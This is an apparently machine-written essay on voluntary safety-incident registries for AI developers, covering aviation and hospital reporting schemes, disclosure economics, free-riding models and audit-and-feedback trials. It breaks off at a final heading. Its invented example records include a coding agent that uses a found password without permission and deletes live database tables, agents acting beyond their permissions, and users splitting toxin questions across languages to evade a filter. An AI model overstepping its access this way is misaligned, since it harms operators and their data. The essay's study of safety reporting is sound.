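# Voluntary incident-reporting registries for AI safety data

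## What a voluntary safety registry is and how it is meant to work

A voluntary safety registry is a scheme in which organisations send records of accidents, near misses or outcomes to a central operator and get back warnings, lessons or comparisons with their peers. No law requires them to take part. Aviation, surgery, nuclear power, rail and the chemical industry have tried versions of it. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff since 1976. AI developers took up the idea later. The member firms of one industry body agreed to share some safety information in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

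Registries pool incident reports because serious accidents are rare at any single organisation, so each one sees only a few of the ways its technology can fail, while the industry as a whole has seen many more. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also point out that even perfectly designed safety policies let some serious harms through, and they see reporting as a way to monitor AI systems once they are in use.

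Pooling the records may not make anyone safer. Health systems around the world set up reporting schemes in the 2000s with high hopes. The World Health Organization concluded in its 2020 guidance, *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems*, that with some exceptions these schemes had produced few major reductions in harm.

### Events and outcomes

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, even if no one was hurt. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions of a near miss vary. Suppose a nurse connects the wrong unit of blood to a patient's drip. If a colleague notices before the transfusion starts, WHO calls it a near miss. If the blood goes in but happens to be compatible, WHO calls it a no-harm incident, because the error reached the patient. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from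 General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a survey of reporting in nine safety-critical industries, classes both as near misses because neither caused harm. This definition is easier to apply across industries. Two hospitals that use different definitions will report different counts for identical events.

An event-reporting system collects accounts of single incidents and near misses. In ASRS, for example, a pilot who lined up with the wrong runway writes down what happened and why. The explanation is the valuable part, because a flight recorder can show that an aircraft broke its altitude limit, but often only the crew can explain why. Event-reporting systems usually have no record of the flights on which nothing went wrong.

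An outcome registry collects the same data on every case, or on a fixed sample of cases, including those in which nothing went wrong. NSQIP, the surgical registry of the American College of Surgeons, works this way. *Registries for Evaluating Patient Outcomes* (Gliklich, Leavy and Dreyer, 2020) defines a patient registry by its uniform data, specified outcomes and defined patient population. It also separates harms that a registry collects as part of its standard data from harms that people report unprompted. A registry that relies on unprompted reports cannot be used to calculate a reliable rate of harm.

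### Who knows who reported

In a confidential scheme, the operator knows who sent each report but does not reveal it, while in an anonymous scheme the operator does not know either. A public scheme names the source to everyone. Anonymity protects the reporter best, but it prevents analysts from asking the reporter about an account that makes no sense. ASRS avoids this problem by keeping reports confidential at first and making them anonymous later. An analyst may call the reporter to clarify a detail, and staff then remove the name and destroy the original report, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains.

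The operator's other roles also matter. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, judged that pilots would not confide in a body that could punish them, so it asked NASA to take the reports, according to NASA's *ASRS*. NASA (2021) states that the scheme is neither a whistleblowing system nor an accountability or enforcement system. Wei and Heim find that few schemes combine learning with accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People who expect a fine do not volunteer reports. A voluntary registry therefore usually gives up the power to punish and needs another way to get its members to act.

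### From an event to a change in practice

Before anyone can report an incident, somebody has to notice it. Studies that WHO cites found that hospital reporting systems detect only 7–15% of adverse events, meaning incidents that cause preventable harm. The missed events include some that nobody noticed and some that people noticed but did not report. Reporting rates can be much higher in other fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems, probably in part because a bird strike is harder to overlook than a slightly wrong dose.

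ASRS takes reports from individuals, who get limited protection from penalties in return. A company deciding whether to report has other risks to consider, such as lawsuits or competitors using what it discloses. NASA warns that organisations may be tempted to suppress useful information that makes them look bad.

The operator then sorts the reports and removes identifying details. At ASRS, two analysts screen each report within five working days and group reports of the same event. Removing identifying details also removes information: until 1995, according to the FAA, the staff deleted even the make and model of the aircraft, which is a serious loss to anyone looking for a defect in one model. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small industry, where a detailed account from one of half a dozen companies may identify its source even without a name.

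Analysts then look for patterns in the reports. WHO judges that large databases are particularly good for finding clusters of rare events that no single site would recognise, but weak when analysts only count all incidents by type. WHO also notes that a thousand reports may be a thousand people's opinions, each formed within minutes of the event, so a suspicious cluster is a reason to investigate but seldom explains what happened.

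In return, an event-reporting system sends members alerts and lessons. By the end of 2023, ASRS had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alert messages, roughly one for every 280 reports. An outcome registry sends each member a peer comparison, which shows that member's results beside those of similar members.

Reports do not always lead to changes in practice. NASA has no authority to correct the hazards that ASRS uncovers, so it relies on the cooperation of those who do. According to WHO, understanding a failure does not automatically prevent the next one, and the usual responses (a new guideline, a one-off training session, an alert) are fairly weak. The number of reports a registry receives is therefore a poor measure of its worth. Many hospitals nonetheless celebrate rising totals, while other industries concentrate on properly investigating serious or surprising events.

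### Four ways a registry could improve safety

The most obvious way a registry can help is by telling one organisation about a hazard another has already met. According to NASA, a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided flying into high ground in 1974 while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for telling other airlines, and six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit a mountain there. Organisations can learn this way from a single report, without statistics. But a member has to recognise that the event is worth reporting, the report has to keep its useful detail after names are removed, and someone who faces the same hazard has to read it in time.

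A member might also discover that it performs worse than its peers. Measuring someone's practice against a standard or against peers and giving them the result is called audit and feedback. Incident reports alone can't support this comparison, because it requires common definitions, a count of all cases, a correction for how difficult those cases were, and enough cases from each member to distinguish real differences from chance. A member that gets a poor result still has to find out what it is doing differently.

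Peer pressure is a separate mechanism, although the same table of results may trigger it. Managers who would tolerate a poor result in private may be unwilling to tolerate it in front of colleagues from rival firms. This only works if members can see one another's results or must answer to one another for how they respond to them. Either arrangement is hard to reconcile with confidentiality, so a registry may have to choose between more candour and more pressure.

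Finally, a registry could bring about a coordinated fix for hazards in things that no reporter controls, such as an airport, a chart or shared software. After an ASRS notice in 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake the pavement it marked for pavement in use. Hospitals had a similar problem with concentrated potassium chloride, which killed patients who were accidentally given it in their drips. As WHO describes, they reduced the risk by locking up the concentrated solutions and releasing them only with special authorisation. Such fixes depend on someone who has authority over the shared hazard and is willing to use it.

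Evidence that one of these mechanisms works does not show that the others do. In the same industry, alerts about new hazards could save lives while showing people their ranking achieves nothing, or the reverse.

### Rates, denominators and risk adjustment

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020. Reports fell by 39% because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, not because flying became 39% safer. Turning a count into a rate requires a denominator, which is the amount of activity (flights, operations, or sessions with an AI system).

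A rate can still mislead if some members take on harder cases. Risk adjustment corrects for this by asking how many bad outcomes an average member would have had with the same cases. Take an invented hospital that performs 200 operations. Across the whole registry, low-risk patients suffer complications 2.5% of the time and high-risk patients 10% of the time. This hospital treated 160 low-risk patients, from whom one would expect 4 complications, and 40 high-risk patients, from whom one would expect another 4. It observed 12. The observed-to-expected ratio is therefore

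12 / (160 × 0.025 + 40 × 0.10) = 12 / 8 = 1.5,

or half as many complications again as an average member would have had with that mix of patients.

Suppose a second hospital also performs 200 operations, on 50 low-risk and 150 high-risk patients, and observes 13 complications. Its raw complication rate is 6.5%, worse than the first hospital's 6%. But the expected number of complications for its patients is 16.25, so its ratio of observed to expected complications is 0.8, and it ranks better than the first hospital after adjustment.

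The ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence of poor care, because with 8 complications expected, an average hospital would have 12 or more about one time in ten by chance. If the hospital had 120 complications against 80 expected, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very poor explanation. The ratio also depends on what members record, since a hospital that describes its patients as sicker than they are raises its expected count and lowers its ratio. It is also relative to other members' results, so if every member improves equally and the registry recalculates its expected counts from the new data, every ratio stays the same.

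### Who joins, and what they send

Participation selection is the bias that arises because organisations that join a registry differ from those that don't. Gliklich and colleagues distinguish the target population, to which a registry's findings are supposed to apply, from the actual population whose data it holds. The two can differ widely when joining is voluntary. If the hospitals that join are those with well-staffed safety departments, members will have better results than non-members before the registry has had any effect. Hospitals may also join because they have done badly. A hospital that joins after a terrible year will probably improve the next year, because unusually bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and the improvement may be wrongly attributed to the registry.

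Reporting selection is the bias that arises because members detect or submit only some of their incidents. The FAA lists several reasons for it in aviation: some people have never heard of ASRS, motivation differs between groups of staff, and an event may not seem serious enough to report. Some reporters may also file to limit their own culpability. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends, though it considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

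Report counts can make a more dangerous hospital look safer. If one hospital has 200 adverse events in a year and reports 7% of them, and another has 100 and reports 15% (the two ends of the range WHO gives), the first files 14 reports and the second files 15. If the first hospital then halves its adverse events and starts reporting 15% of them, its count rises to 15 even though it has become safer. An outcome registry is less exposed to this problem because it collects data on every case in its sample, but someone still has to recognise and record each complication.

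### What an AI developer could submit

For an AI developer, the equivalent material is deployment safety data, which records how its systems behave in real use, including use inside the company and tests connected to live systems. The data covers incidents, near misses, misuse and safeguard failures, as well as how much the systems were used. Three invented records illustrate the range. In these examples, an agent is an AI system that takes actions such as editing files or sending messages.

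- A coding agent had the job of repairing a failed test on an internal system. It found a database password in a configuration file, used it without permission and deleted three tables from a live service. Staff restored them from a backup within 50 minutes.
- Over four days, 31 accounts split forbidden questions about a toxin across several languages to get past a filter. Six of them obtained an answer that the filter should have blocked. Engineers closed the gap on the fifth day.
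- Reviewers examined a random sample of 20,000 of the month's 3.1 million agent sessions. In 14 of them the agent acted outside its permissions, and in another 9 a human approver stopped it just before it did.

Other developers could act on the stray password or the language trick right away, without knowing how often either occurs. The filter failure is also close to what members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share, which includes vulnerabilities and ways around safeguards. The monthly sample instead gives a rate, 7 unauthorised actions per 10,000 sessions, which a registry could in principle compare with another company's. But the comparison would be meaningful only if both companies defined sessions and permissions the same way, their reviewers were equally good at spotting unauthorised actions, and the registry adjusted for agents that do riskier work. The Frontier Model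 Forum warns that vague definitions leave each organisation to interpret the criteria in its own way, which undermines comparability.

Evidence can answer several questions that determine whether a registry of such records would change anything. Will companies share lessons that their competitors or a court could use? Do organisations act differently after seeing their results beside those of their peers, and would they have done so anyway? Do members improve faster than outsiders who were similar at the start? Do warnings reach people who can remove the hazard, and do those people remove it? How much of any apparent success is due to who joined and what they chose to submit?

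## Economic theory: when organisations share safety information and when they withhold it

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller withholds, so the seller does best to disclose everything. Economists call this result unravelling. If it applied to safety data, an organisation could not keep its safety record private and hope that outsiders would assume it was about average, so nobody would need to persuade firms to report. But the conditions are demanding, and a confidential registry does not meet several of them.

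### Unravelling

Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, given its size, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says there are at least six apples in the box, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

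The same reasoning works with many firms. Suppose firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 (these numbers are invented) and customers value each firm at the score they expect it to have. If every firm keeps quiet, customers value them all at 50. Any firm with a score above 50 then gains by publishing it. Once those firms publish, the silent ones average 25, so firms with scores between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until customers take silence to mean a score of zero.

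Milgrom derived full disclosure from a game between a buyer and a salesman who may report or conceal each piece of data about his product, but can't misreport any. The game also has an outcome in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom set this outcome aside as unnatural because a buyer should not ignore precise information that bears on the purchase. The outcome is easier to imagine with safety data, since a company that chooses a coding agent on price and speed may never look at how often the agent exceeds its permissions.

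Unravelling depends on four main assumptions:

- Firms may be vague or silent, but they cannot lie.
- Making a statement and checking it cost nothing, as with the number of apples in a box.
- Buyers know that the firm has the information and can tell when it is holding some back. In effect, Milgrom notes, they must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- Buyers draw the sceptical conclusion and pay a silent firm less.

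Grossman also assumed that the buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, to give the seller the greatest temptation to hide information. His result does not depend on this assumption.

Incident reports fit these assumptions badly. The apple seller can prove his good news by letting the buyer count the apples, but a developer whose agents caused no incidents this month has nothing to submit. Outsiders can't distinguish it from one that had ten incidents and reported none. An outcome registry comes closer to Grossman's case because a member can demonstrate a low rate of harm over a known number of cases.

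Grossman showed that a warranty can reveal quality when statements about it are too expensive to check. A carmaker may be unable to prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns, which everyone can observe. Buyers will suspect that a carmaker that refuses to make this promise builds bad cars. A developer could similarly promise to compensate customers for any data its agents delete. That might reassure the customers, but other developers would not learn from it how to prevent the deletions.

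*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed research on healthcare, education, finance and other markets, and concluded that unravelling often does not happen in practice. Economists have offered two main explanations.

### Disclosure costs

In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia published a model in which disclosure has a cost. Return to the firms with scores from 0 to 100, and suppose that publishing a score costs 10. Some firms now stay silent. Call the highest score among them *t*. The silent firms average *t*/2, so that is how customers value them. A firm whose score is exactly *t* does equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, which means that

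*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

The bottom fifth of firms stay silent, and customers value each of them at 10. This valuation is right on average, because customers know that silent firms have poor scores. But they can't distinguish a firm with a score of 19 from a firm with a score of 1, and the better firm won't pay 10 to publish its score because it would be left with 9, less than the 10 it gets by staying silent. If publishing costs 25, half of the firms stay silent, and if it costs 50, all of them do.

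In *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), a later survey of this research, Verrecchia suggested that the most compelling cost of disclosure is giving away proprietary information. This is a concern for AI developers because a useful account of how someone got past a safeguard may also reveal how the safeguard works. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, this cost can fall over time, so a firm may eventually release what it withholds today. A registry could therefore accept reports after a developer has fixed the problem, though other developers would then get their warning late.

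The precision of a firm's information may also affect whether it discloses. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes a second result of Verrecchia's, from 1990, in which firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. That would be a reason to give members precise definitions of an incident. However, Verrecchia acknowledges that other models produce the opposite result, and says more generally that results in this field are highly sensitive to modelling assumptions.

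### Doubt about what a firm knows

The other explanation is that outsiders may not know whether a firm has any information to disclose. Milgrom noticed this possibility but left it for others. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price but not affect its future earnings. One answer, as Verrecchia explains, is that a manager with bad news can pass for a manager with no news.

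Suppose there are 900 firms with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and disclosure is free. A hundred of the firms have never measured their own safety and so have nothing to publish. Their scores average 50. The other 800 know their scores, and the 200 of them that score below 25 keep quiet. Those 200 average 12.5. The average across all 300 silent firms is therefore

(100 × 50 + 200 × 12.5) / 300 = 25.

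Customers value every silent firm at 25, so a firm that knows its score does better to publish it if it is above 25 and hide it if it is below. Two hundred firms can hide low scores because customers can't distinguish them from the 100 firms that don't know theirs. If the share of firms that don't know their scores rises from a ninth to a quarter, the threshold for publishing rises from 25 to about 33.

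This matters for safety data because an organisation can plausibly claim not to know about its incidents. Hospital reporting systems miss most adverse events, so a hospital that reports few incidents can always blame poor detection. A firm may even prefer not to look for incidents. Verrecchia mentions work by Matthews and Postlewaite on how a duty to report information affects a firm's willingness to gather it. Minimum standards for monitoring would therefore improve the data and also make silence harder to excuse, because if everyone knows that every developer reviews a sample of its agents' sessions, no developer can credibly claim that it had nothing to report.

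### What confidentiality changes

In a confidential registry, outsiders can't see which incidents each developer has reported, so customers can't penalise a developer for withholding an incident or reward one for reporting everything. This largely removes the pressure that drives unravelling.

Confidentiality also reduces the risk that a candid report will end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A registry that promises it therefore gives up the penalty for silence but makes reporting less risky. Whether it gets more reports depends on which effect is larger, and few models address this choice directly. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, observe that researchers have studied whether, what and how firms disclose but have neglected whom they disclose to.

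Some pressure can remain if the registry publishes a list of its members, because customers can ask why a particular developer is missing. This pressure encourages developers to join, which outsiders can see, but does little to affect what they submit afterwards. A developer could join for the sake of its reputation and then submit very little.

The operator can see more than outsiders, but it has limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable items. Similarly, if an operator asks each member for its five most instructive incidents, the member may send the five that embarrass it least. The operator would need some way of checking the member's own records to detect this.

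One remedy is to have members commit to reporting before they know what they will have to report. Verrecchia distinguishes firms that choose a disclosure policy in advance from firms that decide case by case once they have the information. In many models, firms do better by committing in advance, although the best commitment is sometimes to disclose nothing. For example, firms that compete by choosing how much to produce do best to commit to sharing information about their costs and withholding information about demand, while firms that compete on price do best to share demand information and withhold cost information. These results concern commercial information, so we can't infer from them which commitment would suit safety data. But the distinction fits the two kinds of registry quite well, since members of an outcome registry commit in advance, while members of an event-reporting system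 decide after something has gone wrong, when their lawyers have the most influence on the decision.

### Safety lessons as a public good

If customers can't reward openness, a member needs another reason to contribute. The chance to learn from other members' incidents gives it one only if access to their reports depends on submitting its own, since otherwise it can read them without contributing.

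Safety warnings are close to what economists call a public good, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep anyone from using. In the Dulles case, a warning from United to other airlines' pilots would have helped TWA a great deal but done little for United. When a report mostly benefits others and the burden falls on the reporter, each organisation is tempted to free ride by learning from its peers' reports without filing its own.

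Economists studied this problem closely in computer security, after the US government encouraged industries to set up centres for sharing information about attacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that spend money on protecting themselves and can share what they learn. In the model, firms that share information spend less on security because they can rely partly on one another's work. Overall security may rise or fall, depending on how useful the shared information is and how far spending drops.

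In a simplified example with invented numbers, two firms each spend 90 on security. They then agree to share information, and half of each firm's spending produces knowledge that the other can use. Each can cut its spending to 60 and get 30 worth of protection from the other, which leaves it as safe as before at two-thirds of the cost. But if one firm stops sharing and still receives the other's information, it keeps its 90 worth of protection while its partner drops to 60. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn concluded that without some incentive to honour the agreement, firms will renege and the industry will spend too little on security.

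Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They modelled rivals whose customers care about security, and found that sharing information and investing in security each strengthen the incentive to do the other. Sharing was also more valuable for larger firms, and when the rivals' products were closer substitutes. Close rivals gain in this model because better security raises demand for both firms' products and eases price competition. The leading AI developers are large and sell similar products, so they seem to be good candidates for sharing, provided that their customers notice safety and pay for it, though a confidential registry makes safety harder for customers to notice.

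A registry member may have less reason to report when others do, even if it has no wish to free ride. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied several informed parties trying to influence the same audience. Under some conditions, when disclosure is costly, each party discloses less if the others disclose more, and the audience can end up worse off with more sources. When concealment is costly instead, disclosure by one party encourages the others to disclose. The model fits registries only loosely, because their members are not mainly trying to persuade anyone, but it gives a reason to doubt that doubling the membership would double the information a registry gains.

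### Access for contributors only

A registry can discourage free riding by sharing its lessons only with members that contribute reports. Contributing is then worthwhile for any organisation that gains more from others' reports than it loses by sending its own. The value of membership therefore depends on which other organisations belong.

In a hypothetical registry with six AI developers, A to F, each gains 2 from every other developer that contributes. Contributing costs A 1, B 3, C 5, D 7, E 9 and F 11. With all six in the registry, each gains 10, which is less than F's cost of 11, so F leaves. The other five now gain 8 each, which is less than E's cost of 9, so E leaves too.

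| Members | Gain to each | Highest cost | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 11 | F |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | E |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | D |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | C |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |

All six leave the registry, although by staying they would have gained 60 between them at a total cost of 36. The collapse starts because F considers only its own loss of 1 and ignores the 10 that its reports are worth to the others. Paying F slightly more than 1 would keep all six in.

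Suppose that a new law protects contributors from lawsuits over what they report, and that this halves every developer's cost. F's cost falls to 5.5, which is less than the 10 that each member gains, so all six stay. A cut of a tenth would have been enough to keep F, since it would lower F's cost to 9.9, but the registry would then collapse as soon as any one member left for an unrelated reason. With costs halved, it could lose any two members and the remaining four would still want to stay.

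Legal protection doesn't solve the problem of starting the registry. The first developer to join would have no one to learn from, so even A would bear its cost of 0.5 and gain nothing. If A and B join together, each gains 2, which is more than their costs of 0.5 and 1.5. C then has two contributors to learn from, which makes joining worthwhile, and the rest follow. Someone therefore has to bring the first two in at the same time. Legal protection also can't remove every cost. Even if a court can't use a report, a competitor can still learn from it, and antitrust law may limit what rivals can tell each other.

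The rule has two weaknesses that the example does not show. First, it depends on the operator being able to recognise a contribution. A member could keep its access by sending in trivial reports, while a member with no incidents would have nothing to send and might lose its access. Requiring a fixed sample of sessions from every member would avoid this problem. Second, exclusion keeps warnings from developers who may need them. Letting one more developer read a report takes almost no extra resources, and if an excluded developer's agent goes on to delete a hospital's records, the hospital is harmed by a rule meant to discipline the developer.

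### Repeated dealings and shared reputation

The models so far may underestimate how willing AI developers are to share reports, because there are few developers and they deal with one another for years. If one withholds its reports, the others may later withhold theirs in response.

Suppose the six developers, with their costs halved, give each other open access every year but agree to stop sharing for good if anyone holds back. F gains 10 a year and pays 5.5, so cooperation is worth 4.5 a year to it. If it withholds its reports, it gets 10 in the first year and nothing afterwards. Let *d* be how much F cares about next year's gain compared with this year's, so that *d* = 0.9 means that 10 next year is worth 9 today. Then F cooperates if

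4.5 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 10, so *d* ≥ 0.55.

That isn't a demanding requirement for a firm that expects to stay in business, but it assumes that the others notice within a year. If they take two years, *d* has to be at least about 0.74. If confidentiality prevents them from ever noticing, the threat has no effect, and only the operator can enforce the agreement. Repetition can also stop members from cheating only if the agreement benefits them. With the original costs, F would lose 1 every year by cooperating, so even a patient F would have no reason to cooperate.

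Reputation can work similarly between a firm and its audience. Verrecchia cites a 2000 model by Stocken in which a manager makes statements that nobody can verify at the time. Over many periods, concern for his reputation may be enough to make the manager reveal everything he knows. This would work in a safety registry only if the truth came out often enough for members to learn whom to trust.

Developers may also share a reputation. If the public blames the whole industry for one company's disaster, each developer gains when its reports help a rival avoid one. In the six-developer example with the original costs, suppose that this shared reputation gives each developer an extra benefit of slightly more than 1 from contributing. This modest benefit prevents the registry's complete collapse, because F now stays. It also allows an empty registry to reach full membership, since A is willing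 to join alone, B then finds it worth joining, and the remaining four follow in turn.

An industry's good reputation is a public good, and Dranove and Jin point out that firms can free ride on it, enjoying public trust that other firms have earned. A small developer may reasonably think that its reports will make little difference. A shared reputation also gives firms a common interest in keeping embarrassing news from the public, which may make them more open within a confidential registry and more determined to prevent any disclosure outside it.

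### Predictions to test

The six-developer example predicts that members with the highest costs leave first, but it doesn't identify them. They may be the developers with the worst records, since their reports are the most damaging. In that case, the remaining members will look safer than the industry as a whole, and the registry will lose the incident reports it most needs. But a developer with many problems may also have the most to learn, which gives it a reason to stay. The example leaves this out by assuming that all members gain equally. Studies of other voluntary programmes can help if they compare the earlier records of those that joined, stayed out and left.

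Legal protection should increase reporting. In Verrecchia's model, when disclosure costs less, the firms that start to disclose have worse news than those already disclosing. The added reports should therefore describe more serious incidents, and a rise only in reports of trivial faults would not fit the model. To test this, researchers would need an independent estimate of how many serious incidents occurred, perhaps from an audit of members' logs. Without one, they could mistake a rise in incidents for a greater willingness to report them.

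Letting only contributors read a registry's reports could increase or reduce the information it collects. Members who had been reading without contributing should start reporting if they value the lessons enough, and leave if they don't. A registry that introduces this rule should therefore track its membership and the content of its reports together, because the average member may contribute more while the registry collects less information overall.

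In the two security models, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn predict that members will spend less on their own safety once they share information, while Gal-Or and Ghose predict that they will spend more. Lower spending wouldn't prove that a registry had failed, since members might be getting the same protection for less money, so researchers would need to measure harm as well. If repeated dealings sustain sharing, a developer's reporting should fall once it expects to be bought or to leave the market.

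## Randomised trials of feedback and peer comparison

Researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials of audit and feedback in healthcare. In a typical trial, some doctors get figures on how well they follow a recommended practice, often alongside their colleagues' figures, and others don't. The feedback usually improves practice a little. A few trials took place inside voluntary registries, where the control hospitals were also members, so they measured the effect of extra help beyond that of membership.

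### The Cochrane reviews

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has pooled these trials several times. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, 2012) reviewed 140 of them. The median improvement was 4.3 percentage points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. A gain of that size would take doctors from following a recommendation in 60 of every 100 cases to following it in about 64. A quarter of the interventions improved practice by 16 points or more, while another quarter improved it by half a point at most or made it worse.

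In 2025 Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues published an update with 292 trials. The median improvement was now 2.7 points, and at least a quarter of the outcomes showed no improvement. The median treats every outcome equally. When the reviewers gave larger trials more weight, the mean improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

The lower median doesn't show that feedback has become less effective, because the two reviews used different inclusion rules. In 2012 the reviewers included a trial that combined several measures only if feedback was the core of the package, whereas in 2025 they included any trial in which at least one group received feedback. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, an analysis of the earlier editions, notes that three Cochrane reviews over ten years all concluded that feedback generally brings small but potentially important improvements.

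These averages often include the effects of other interventions used alongside feedback. In the 2025 review, 56% of the groups in the trials also received education and 15% received reminders, and effects were larger when feedback was combined with more of these interventions. The reviewers judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias and rated the evidence overall as moderately certain. Xu, Brown and colleagues (2025) addressed a narrower question in *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*. They found that feedback reduced prescribing, but its effect still differed substantially between trials.

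### When feedback works better

In the 2025 review, feedback had larger effects when practice was poor to begin with. It was also more effective when it described an individual clinician's work, compared that clinician with top performers or a benchmark, and included a specific plan for improvement. Conversation worked better than written reports or lectures alone. Involving a local champion, a respected colleague whom the recipient already knew, also made feedback more effective.

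A registry can't easily meet some of these conditions. It usually measures a whole organisation, not the individuals in it. *Improving antibiotic prescribing for pediatric acute respiratory tract infections*, a trial comparing individual feedback with clinic feedback, suggests how much this may weaken the effect of feedback. Appropriate prescribing rose by an average of 24.8 points in the group given individual feedback and 17.3 points in the group given clinic feedback.

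Registries also tend to compare members with the average, as the observed-to-expected ratio does. Ivers and colleagues found no significant benefit from comparison with the average of all peers. One plausible reason is that about half of recipients learn they are better than average and conclude they have nothing to fix. A registry could instead show members the results of its best performers, if it has enough cases from each to distinguish good practice from luck.

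The evidence on these features is weaker than the evidence that feedback works. Reviewers mostly compared trials that had a feature with trials that lacked it, and those trials differed in other ways too. The 2012 edition of the review linked repeated feedback to larger effects, but the 2025 edition linked it to smaller ones. The smaller effects may arise because recipients stop reading repeated reports, or because researchers choose repeated feedback for habits that are especially hard to change. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback are more reliable. Their results favour feedback that includes peer comparison and feedback that helps recipients find and act on the most important problems.

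### Trials inside voluntary registries

In 2003 Bruce Ferguson and colleagues published a trial conducted within the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' national database, a voluntary registry of heart operations. It covered 359 hospitals and 267,917 patients who had coronary bypass surgery, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Continuous Quality Improvement in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft* (2010). It tested whether an inexpensive campaign could spread two practices that earlier studies had linked to fewer deaths. One was giving patients beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, before the operation. The other was using an artery from the chest wall for the bypass in patients over 75.

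*Continuous quality improvement increases use of process measures in hospitals* describes a trial in which researchers randomly divided hospitals into three groups. They sent material on beta-blockers to 124 hospitals and material on the artery graft to a second group, and used the third as the control. According to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, the use of beta-blockers rose by 7.3 points in the hospitals that received material on them and by 3.6 points in the control hospitals. Use of the artery graft rose by 8.7 points in the hospitals that received material on it and by 5.4 points in the control hospitals. AHRQ describes only the beta-blocker difference as significant.

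The control hospitals belonged to the same database, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of membership itself. The control hospitals' improvement might have come from the registry, new research or other changes in heart surgery at the time. The campaign had a larger effect at hospitals that performed few bypass operations. AHRQ suggests that the Society's sponsorship may have given these smaller centres materials and leadership they would otherwise have lacked.

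Later evidence cast doubt on one of the two practices. CTSNet's *Preoperative Beta-Blocker Use Should Not Be a Quality Metric* describes a study of nearly 44,000 bypass patients in the same database, in which beta-blockers before surgery had no effect on deaths or complications after risk adjustment. The study wasn't randomised, so it doesn't prove the drugs are useless. But hospitals may have worked to adopt a practice that didn't help their patients, and their scores would still have improved.

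*Collaborative quality improvement to promote evidence based surfactant for preterm infants* (Horbar, Carpenter and colleagues, 2004) reported a much larger change. The trial took place in the Vermont Oxford Network, a voluntary network of neonatal intensive care units that keeps a database on very small newborns. Premature babies often lack surfactant, a substance that stops the air sacs in the lungs from collapsing. Earlier reviews had found that giving it preventively reduced the risk of death by 40%, and that early treatment worked better than late, but few babies received it that way in practice.

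The researchers randomly assigned 57 units to get help and 57 to serve as controls. The help had several parts:

- In July 2000 each unit received a confidential report on when it gave surfactant, with a comparison to its peers.
- In September 56 of the 57 units sent teams to a workshop. The teams reviewed the evidence, set their own goals and planned small changes to test at home.
- Afterwards they kept in touch through quarterly conference calls and an email list.

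The control units received the confidential reports that the network routinely prepares for every member.

Among babies born in 2001, the median time from birth to the first dose was 21 minutes in the units that got help and 78 minutes in the control units. Horbar and colleagues reported a 37% increase in treatment in the delivery room. Earlier trials that combined education with feedback had a median improvement of 3%.

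The control units' results are at least as informative about registries. These units received their routine reports throughout 2000 and 2001, and neither the share of babies they treated nor the timing of treatment changed significantly. Horbar and colleagues concluded that feedback alone isn't enough to produce changes as large as the ones they saw. The timing of the other units' improvement supports this conclusion. The special reports went out in July 2000, but the lasting improvement began in the last quarter of the year, after the workshop. Still, units may have needed a few months to respond, and the trial did not test the parts of the package separately. Horbar was the network's chief executive, which gave him an interest in the outcome, though the statistician analysed the main results without knowing which units had received help.

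Earlier treatment did not significantly reduce deaths, but the trial may have been too small to detect a reduction. The researchers had planned for a 60% increase in delivery-room treatment but achieved 37%, and other advances in care had probably left fewer deaths for surfactant to prevent. The confidence interval included the benefit found in earlier reviews. The trial shows that a registry can change what its members do if it offers much more than a report, but it does not establish whether the change saved lives.

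### Peer comparison and antibiotics

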